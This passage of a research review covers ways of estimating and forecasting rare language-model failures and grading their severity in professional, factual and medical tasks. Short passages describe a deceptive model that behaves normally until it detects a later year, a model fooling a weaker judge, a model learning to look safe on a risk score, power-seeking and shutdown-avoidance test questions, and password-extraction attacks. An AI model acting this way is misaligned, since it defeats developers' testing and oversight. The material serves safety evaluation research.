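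The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar with a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Calculating this doesn't require finding an input that activates them all. But the estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the same circumstances activate all 20 features together, the true probability is 1 in 100.

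The centre's simplest general method starts with a description of the whole distribution of inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates approximately how each layer of the network changes it. The method then uses the description of the final layer to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

The centre itself considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed its results. For example, a network might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer, calculate it again in the next layer, and check whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method without information about how the first answer was computed would treat the two as separate coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

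The description may also allow combinations of activations that no real input could produce, which makes the estimate wrong for any network that checks its own consistency. Ruling out all such combinations doesn't solve this, because the estimate can then be above zero only if some real input causes the failure, and finding out whether one exists may be as hard as the original search.

In 2024 the centre said that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. Wu and Hilton, who work there, published the experiments. They used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated how often random text would make each model predict a particular unlikely next token. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs. Each method had to produce its estimates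 with about 65,000 runs.

One of their methods split each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods partly because they could offer a new way to make failures rarer. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure directly, whereas doing this with importance sampling amounts to the usual practice of finding bad inputs and training on them.

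Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searching over inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations tends to overestimate, probably because uncorrelated parts of the activations are not always independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened.

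It usually did better than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the method that overestimates could do better. Such a method might well be the better choice for a catastrophic failure, where a wrong estimate of zero could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

The centre's most recent result is more encouraging, although it concerns a much simpler kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks with random weights, the numbers that training would normally set. They estimated the average output without running any samples through the network, and in some cases their estimates were over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The advantage grew as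 the event became rarer, which is what the programme needs. However, their theorems don't cover the structure that a network gains from training, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works on a language model that people use.

### Access, judges and undefined failures

Importance sampling over answers, as Angell and colleagues do it, requires access to the model's weights, and so do the methods based on activations. An outside auditor would therefore need the developer's cooperation to use either on a closed model. Kim and colleagues only had to run their three models, one of which was closed. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, and the results may differ for current systems that do.

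Every method also needs a way to decide whether an output counts as a failure. Mistakes by an automated judge are especially damaging in importance sampling. In the earlier example, each of the 100 harmful answers had a weight of about 0.0005. The 400 harmless answers had an average weight of about 1.25, because the altered version produces them slightly less often than the original. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer, that answer adds about 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure rate.

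With only about 100 flagged answers, a person could read them all. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because if the judge always misses one kind of failure, the estimate for that kind will be zero no matter how many samples the tester draws.

The Alignment Research Center expects this to become a serious problem when the model is more capable than its judge. The model could then take a harmful action that the judge had no chance of recognising, and still appear safe. The organisation suggests using a weaker but trusted model as the judge and giving it extra time, the chance to question the stronger model, and permission to run its own experiments. The trusted model could also flag anything it didn't understand. The organisation admits that it doesn't know how to build a good enough judge.

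These methods also require someone to define the failure in advance. A developer who estimates that a model gives instructions for a certain crime once in a billion answers still doesn't know whether it invents legal precedents or deletes files. The developer can add up estimates for all the failures on a list, but will still have no estimate for the category that Kaplan and Garrick wanted for scenarios nobody has thought of. These methods measure known risks more precisely, but people may mistake a very small number for evidence about the unknown ones.

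An estimate also depends on which inputs the tester considers. The Alignment Research Center suggests starting from a broad distribution, for instance by adding noise to the training data or having other models rewrite it, so that every realistic input has at least some chance of appearing. But the harmful inputs in this distribution may be quite different from the ones people will actually send. In the centre's most extreme example, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet but someone may solve one day, so no tester could produce that input beforehand.

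## Forecasting failures in large deployments from small tests

A developer may measure the elicitation probabilities of a thousand test inputs, but users will send millions of others, and some of those will probably be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict how much riskier they will be. The paper calls each input a query.

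Elicitation probabilities show which queries came closest to a failure, even if every answer in the test was harmless. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, and they use this pattern to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work for a general audience, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

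### Fitting and extending the line

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest as roughly a 1-in-100 score.
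4. Fit a straight line to these ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$\psi(n) = \alpha + \beta \log n$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit.

The double logarithm looks odd, but it keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. Suppose the 1-in-100 query in a test has a probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.01. If the probability kept rising tenfold each time, it would reach 1 for the 1-in-100,000 query and an impossible 10 for the 1-in-a-million query. With the scores, every tenfold increase in rarity instead multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds:

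| Rarity of the query | $-\log p$ | Score | Probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful answer about 13% of the time, even though no query in the test produced it more than about 1% of the time.

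This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast would be 0.29, and at 0.005 it would be 0.04. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but the ten highest scores still depend on which queries happened to be in the test.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each fixed increase in score makes a query rarer by a constant factor, so scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of rarity. This is why Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They argue by analogy, rather than prove, that elicitation scores follow this pattern. In model training, errors fall predictably with more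 optimisation, and trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation. The argument is fairly loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query in a deployment. In the example above, it is about 0.13 for a deployment of 100,000 queries. This measure matters most when an attacker can keep reusing a query that works.

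The behaviour frequency is the share of queries that routinely cause the failure, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, the line reaches a threshold of 0.5 at about one query in 47 million.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. It can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the thousand riskiest of the 100,000 queries would produce about five failures between them, so the aggregate risk is above 99% although the worst query fails only 13% of the time. For a failure that must never happen even once, the aggregate risk is the number to look at.

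### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each, designed to get a model to answer it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all now several generations old. They split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with the actual result.

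They also compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to predict the extremes. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
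| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because it extrapolates from typical queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones. Its forecasts also err on the low side, which is more dangerous than erring high because it gives a developer false confidence.

The Gumbel-tail forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic reports that this rose to 86% when the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so in some of these misses both the forecast and the true value may have been negligible. Still,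 a minority of the forecasts were very bad, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of them.

Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error in forecasts of worst-query risk by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. With only 100 queries, the ten highest scores make up the top tenth of the test, which does not reach far into the tail. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many different test sets of the same size halved the error, which suggests that much of it came from which queries happened to be in the test.

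In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling thousands of answers to every query by calculating the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact, or one keyword from that sentence. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut because a model can reveal the same fact in many other wordings. Their importance sampling is partly meant to replace it.

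Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the shortcut. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that no deployment query would be worse than the worst test query. When no test query reached a probability of 50% but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These results are better than those for fixed sentences, but the largest simulated deployment had only 10,000 queries, and an answer that contains the right keyword isn't necessarily a usable set of instructions.

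The method also worked for users with no harmful intent. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They tried to forecast how likely the model would be to choose the bad option under the worst system prompt. On individual questions, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on the probability scale, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller where a forecast is most useful, when no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely one (0.14 against 0.18). When they averaged over groups of ten questions, the baseline did about as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires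 also applies here, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. Jones and colleagues say they kept to this range because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating that many. They expect the line to extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation, which is how it looks on a logarithmic axis. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six powers of ten, and the experiments covered at most three.

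### Where the line goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error in the worst-case forecast into noise, curvature and a third part that arises when the test lacks some rare kind of input.

The forecasts would be noisy even if the scores lay on a perfectly straight line, because nobody knows exactly how rare the highest scores in a test are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but by luck it could be 1-in-300 or 1-in-5,000. On a logarithmic scale, it is on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line tends to be too steep and the forecast too high. If the tail were perfectly straight, a forecast from 44 test inputs to a deployment of 891 would on average suit a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This may partly explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and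 Niekum show how to correct the average bias, but the random variation remains.

Curvature means the true scores bend away from the forecast line. The forecast is too high if the scores level off among rarer inputs, and too low if they rise faster and faster. How they bend depends on the model, the inputs and the type of score.

The third part is the most worrying for safety. Suppose one query in 10,000 in the earlier example uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no such query, and the developer would still forecast a worst-query risk of 0.13 for the 100,000-query deployment. That deployment would contain about ten queries with the trick, so the true worst-query risk would be 0.9. A better method of fitting the line would not help, because the ordinary queries' scores contain no information about the trick.

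Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the forecast on real prompts that WildChat's metadata marks as toxic. They used eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. It was too low by a factor of about 60 for the smallest Qwen3 model, one of the worse examples.

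An offensive first word is a minor failure, so this experiment doesn't show that forecasts of dangerous behaviour are equally bad. The direction of the error also varies. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to other features of WildChat conversations, such as the length of replies, the forecasts were too high on average. In a separate analysis of offensive first words, with a broader set of flagged prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by always adding the same safety margin.

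### Training a model to be forecastable

Since the shape of the tail depends partly on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which they call forecastability training. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the test set, and measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the deployment. They then adjust the model to reduce this error.

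A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, for instance if its ordinary inputs became as risky as its worst ones. This happened in a trial run without safeguards, where the forecast improved but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore ignores any part of an adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

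They tested the method in two artificial settings. In the first, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) had to keep a password in its instructions secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained with, forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of roughly eight. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the chance of a leak, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

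In the second setting, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, or roughly a factor of four in the error itself. Training the agent to do its task better reduced the squared error by about the same amount (a factor of 15), so targeting the forecast had no clear benefit. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast for its usual bias, their method reduced the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for training the agent on its task.

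These reductions are hard to translate into a benefit for a developer. In the password game, both kinds of training reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and when leaks are that unlikely, the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. The forecasts also improve partly because the model's highest scores move closer together, which makes the errors smaller without making the line any straighter. In a later version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this effect and found no remaining improvement from their main method, although they treat the adjustment as a rough diagnostic.

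Schwarzer and Niekum therefore developed a gentler version that keeps the scores near their original values and limits the squeezing. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the error itself fell by about half. The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. These reductions are much smaller than a factor of 60, but they are more relevant to a developer who wants a reliable forecast for a model that already works. In earlier runs on the WildChat prompts, the main method ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence.

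A model could also learn to look safe on the risk score without being safe otherwise. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger Qwen3 model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

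In the experiments, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tests used only kinds of input that also appeared in training. A model can learn to make strong attacks forecastable only if the developer knows about them or at least has some in the training data. Forecastability training could therefore help when small tests keep missing a known kind of attack, but it offers little protection against one that nobody has collected.

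### When a forecast deserves trust

A forecast describes how a model will behave on a particular set of queries. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* suggests that the regular pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the variety of prompts in their dataset more than the behaviour of the model in any given situation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Their estimates varied substantially with the method they used to generate the prompts, and they warn readers not to treat the numbers as rates of failure in real use.

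Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same distribution of queries. They suggest taking test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to each model and that users find new uses for more capable ones. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a mismatch between test and deployment in the password game. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ enormously in their worst cases, so a test that resembles real use on average may still give a poor forecast.

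For some failures, the main danger is a shift in the inputs. Parulekar and Liu note that jailbreaks, or a model pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, can make a rare failure much more common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test query showed that the year was 2026, all the elicitation probabilities could be close to zero, and the line would predict nothing unusual.

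A forecast is most believable when the queries come from recent real use, the deployment is no more than a hundred or a thousand times larger than the test, and the score measures the actual failure instead of a convenient substitute. A developer with 100,000 queries can also fit the line to 1,000 of them and see whether it predicts the worst results among the other 99,000. Passing this check would be good evidence that noise and curvature aren't distorting the forecast much, but it couldn't reveal a kind of query missing from all 100,000.

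A high forecast is more useful than a low one. If the forecast is that some query in the deployment will reliably produce dangerous instructions, the developer can search for that query by generating more of the riskiest kind, and a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A low forecast shows only that queries like the ones in the test are unlikely to cause the failure.

Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. The developer would keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of incoming queries and use the line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue before the risk is too high. Each forecast then has to cover a much smaller increase in scale than one made before release, and new kinds of query enter the data as users start to send them. This works best for failures whose risk rises gradually, because the first query of a new kind could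 itself do the damage.

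## How severe the failures are

A forecast of how often a model will fail doesn't show how much harm the failures will do, and expected loss depends on both. Most benchmarks only count failures, but a few recent studies of professional work, factual questions and medical advice also grade how bad each failure is.

### Catastrophic failures in professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations. The professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, which took about seven hours each on average, along with their finished work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked work by models and people without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks graded this way, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.

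A model can lose this comparison because of anything from an ugly slide to a dangerous mistake. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs originally contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked more experts to grade a subset of GPT-5's losses by severity.

| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Usable, but worse than the professional's | 48% |
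| Bad and unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Catastrophic | 3% |
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |

If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic, or roughly one task in 55. Some people quote 1.7%, based on a more precise figure of 2.7% for the share of losses that were catastrophic, but the paper's text gives only "roughly 3%".

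The definition of "catastrophic" is broad, covering insults to a customer as well as wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. The true rate could be higher than 1.8%, because nobody graded the severity of errors in work that beat or matched the professional's, and a well-presented report can still contain a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't grade the professionals' work for severity either, so the results can't show whether GPT-5 made catastrophic mistakes more often than the professionals did. They graded losses this way only for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

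Even a rate this low can cancel the savings from using a model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an average task costs $361 when an expert does it, and about $54 less when the expert first reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task only if the attempt isn't good enough. They note that this estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 1.8% of attempts are catastrophic and the expert wrongly accepts one in ten of those, the saving disappears once the average catastrophe costs more than about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, though insulting a customer probably wouldn't.

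### An earthquake scale for wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure severity across many more errors. Wang gave 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and had other AI models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name gets a 1, the wrong year for a major event gets a 2, and citing the wrong law gets a 3. An answer gets a 4 if much of it is invented, for example if it presents a fictitious court case as real.

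Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use to relate the size of earthquakes to their frequency, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a grade of at least $m$, $a$ reflects how many errors there are overall, and $b$ is the slope. A smaller slope means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe. When $b$ is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each additional grade, so out of 1,000 errors of grade 1 or above, 10 would be grade 3 or above. When $b$ is 0.5, 100 of them would be grade 3 or above.

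Wang reports that when people's grades were used, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. Using only the AI judges' grades, he found 31 such pairs. His main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which were both wrong on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. With those slopes, about 49 of every 1,000 DeepSeek errors of grade 1 or above would be grade 3 or above, compared with 6 for Ministral.

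The counts don't support this. In Wang's own table of severe errors, DeepSeek has 4,261 errors of grade 3 or above per million questions, and Ministral has 4,260.

The slopes probably differ because Wang fitted them to different parts of the scale. His method sets a separate starting grade for each model, and in the full results it used all of DeepSeek's errors but only Ministral's errors of grade 2.5 or above. When he included all of Ministral's errors in another check, its slope was about 0.53, slightly flatter than DeepSeek's. When he fitted every slope from grade 3 upwards, only two pairs of models with similar error rates had clearly different slopes.

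A simple count of severe errors gives better evidence for Wang's conclusion. He found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of errors at grade 3 or above. For example, Gemma-3-4B and Llama 4 Maverick were each wrong about 55% of the time in the full test, but Gemma made 371 errors of grade 3 or above and Llama made at most 107. The second AI judge often failed to return grades for small models like Gemma, which may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of a difference this large.

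The AI judges also exaggerated severity. When a person regraded 100 answers in a pilot, only about two in nine of those the judges had graded 3 or above stayed at 3 or above. Human raters were more consistent. On a standard measure of reliability, where 1 is perfect, the average of three people's grades scored 0.85 and the average of two AI judges' grades scored about 0.55. But even a reliable grade on this scale measures how wrong an answer is rather than how much harm it does. An answer that refers to a nonexistent novel could get a 4, while one with a dangerous error in a drug dose might get only a 2.

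Wang also reports that fabrications make up 39% of the most severe errors and none of the mildest. This finding is partly circular, because the top two grades are defined as fabrication.

He did find that predicting severe errors from mild ones can be unreliable. He fitted each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors of grade 3 or above it would make on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. Harder questions made errors of every grade more common, and he could not have predicted that increase from the easy questions.

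### Harm from medical advice

Doctors can grade harm better because they can consider what would happen to a patient who followed the advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They changed details to protect patients' privacy and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

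Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A low rating meant that taking the action would harm the patient, and a high rating meant that leaving it out would. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated the action at the same extreme. This rule is strict, because if each doctor independently had an 80% chance of calling an error severe, all three would do so only about half the time.

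Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused such harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was safer than no care. A reader could not have inferred such a wide range from the models' high scores on medical knowledge tests.

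More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the models left out a test, treatment or follow-up that the patient needed. A safety test that checks only for harmful statements would miss most of the severe errors.

Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look. An AI grader compared each answer with the doctors' list and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, so it was probably strict rather than unreliable.

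*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance when it scored harm from omissions and from bad advice separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice, while Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. Excessive caution from safety training can't fully explain why models withhold useful help, because Llama 4 Maverick, which the study did not rank among the most safety-trained models, had by far the highest omission score (2.28). An Opus model did the grading, and it may have been lenient towards models from its own family.

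Omissions can be especially dangerous in a crisis. *Large language models for late-life depression* assessed 30 crisis responses each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Twelve of ChatGPT's responses were complete, compared with eight of Gemini's and four of Doubao's.

Wu and colleagues compared models with doctors in a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans earned points for including the right actions and avoiding harmful ones, with more weight on actions where a mistake would do more harm. Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

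This comparison uses average scores, so even though they are weighted by severity, it doesn't show that the physicians made more severe errors. A plan could score low because it left out many minor actions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may not have seen some of the counselling and follow-up as part of their job.

### Missed emergencies

In triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, the worst error is usually to tell someone with an emergency to wait. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race, sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was.

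The study's most widely reported result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

According to the study's supplement, however, that 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that hadn't responded fully to an inhaler, which the tool under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which it under-triaged in five of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four more obvious emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%.

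The asthma result is still alarming because the failure was so consistent. The tool often reassured patients that they could still speak in full sentences, although their test results suggested that their breathing might soon fail. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, reports that in one asthma scenario the tool recognised early warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. An average over many kinds of emergency would hide this failure, much as the average hid the untreated patients in the earlier chest drain example.

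The tool was also inconsistent about showing a crisis support message to people who described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the patient had identified a method of suicide. The message appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included test results and vital signs.

ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home. Such an error is usually much less harmful than a missed emergency, but it can be far more common, and a tool could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

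The test format may explain some of the failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points in more natural conversations, where the diabetic emergency received the right advice every time. It also reports that forcing the tool to choose a letter caused failures in some cases. These results are a good reason not to treat the 52% as a rate for real conversations, although a modest rise in average accuracy doesn't show that the severe errors go away.

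Newer models also miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on respiratory questions, using 150 responses from each.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable triage advice | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Severe under-triage | 1.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Major safety errors in high-risk cases | 8% | 14% | 22% |

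The model with the best average also made the fewest severe errors, so the average was a useful guide here. The evidence on severe errors is much weaker, though, because the severe under-triage rates represent only two, five and eight responses. The differences between those rates were not statistically significant, while the differences in acceptable advice were.

Studies like these rarely compare AI with humans. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared both with physicians' assessments. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. These figures count every disagreement equally, so they don't show who made the most dangerous mistakes.

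### Who decides what is severe

Some disagreement about severity comes from careless grading, which more graders or clearer instructions can reduce. But people can also agree on what would happen and still disagree about how bad it is. For example, they may disagree about whether it is worse to send a hundred healthy people to hospital or to delay one patient's treatment by a day. People who design a severity scale have to decide such questions, and readers may not be able to tell how they decided from a single word like "catastrophic".

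Wu and colleagues sensibly asked doctors about medical harm to the patient and told them to ignore costs. The doctors' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But many of them worked at academic medical centres, and doctors at a rural clinic might reasonably have different priorities.

Paying three doctors to rate every action is also expensive. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a group of language models grade medical harm instead. This would make larger tests affordable, but Wang's AI judges flagged far too many answers as severe. Doctors would at least need to check the answers the jury marked as severe and a random sample of the rest, since severe omissions are easy to overlook.

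### Hard cases and real patients

Severity studies usually include a higher share of difficult or urgent cases than ordinary use does. Wu and colleagues used questions that a primary care doctor had found hard enough to send to a specialist, and Wang's questions included traps designed to make models invent things. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 test cases were emergencies. A model that sent every patient to an emergency department would have scored 50% on that test, but it would be right for only 1% of patients in a clinic where one in a hundred needed emergency care.

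This is a strong objection to quoting a study's failure rate as if it applied to all users, but a weaker one to the studies themselves, because a test needs difficult cases to find severe failures. Researchers who know how common each kind of case is can correct for the mix, as Yu and colleagues did with refusal rates.

More ordinary questions can also get unsafe answers. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models, now fairly old, answered 222 patient questions and gave unsafe answers between 5% and 13% of the time.

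### Whether users catch the errors

The studies mostly rate the harm that would result if someone followed the advice exactly, but many people wouldn't. A doctor may notice a wrong dose, and a patient who can barely breathe may go to hospital whatever a chatbot recommends. The ratings are therefore likely to overstate actual harm, perhaps by a lot.

Users probably catch omissions less often than bad advice. A doctor can see a dangerous recommendation and question it, but will notice a missing test only if they know the patient needs it. Suppose users catch 90% of severe errors that involve bad advice but only 30% of severe omissions. If 80% of severe errors are omissions, as in Wu and colleagues' results, users would miss 58% of all severe errors. These catch rates are invented, and good measurements of the real ones would be very useful.

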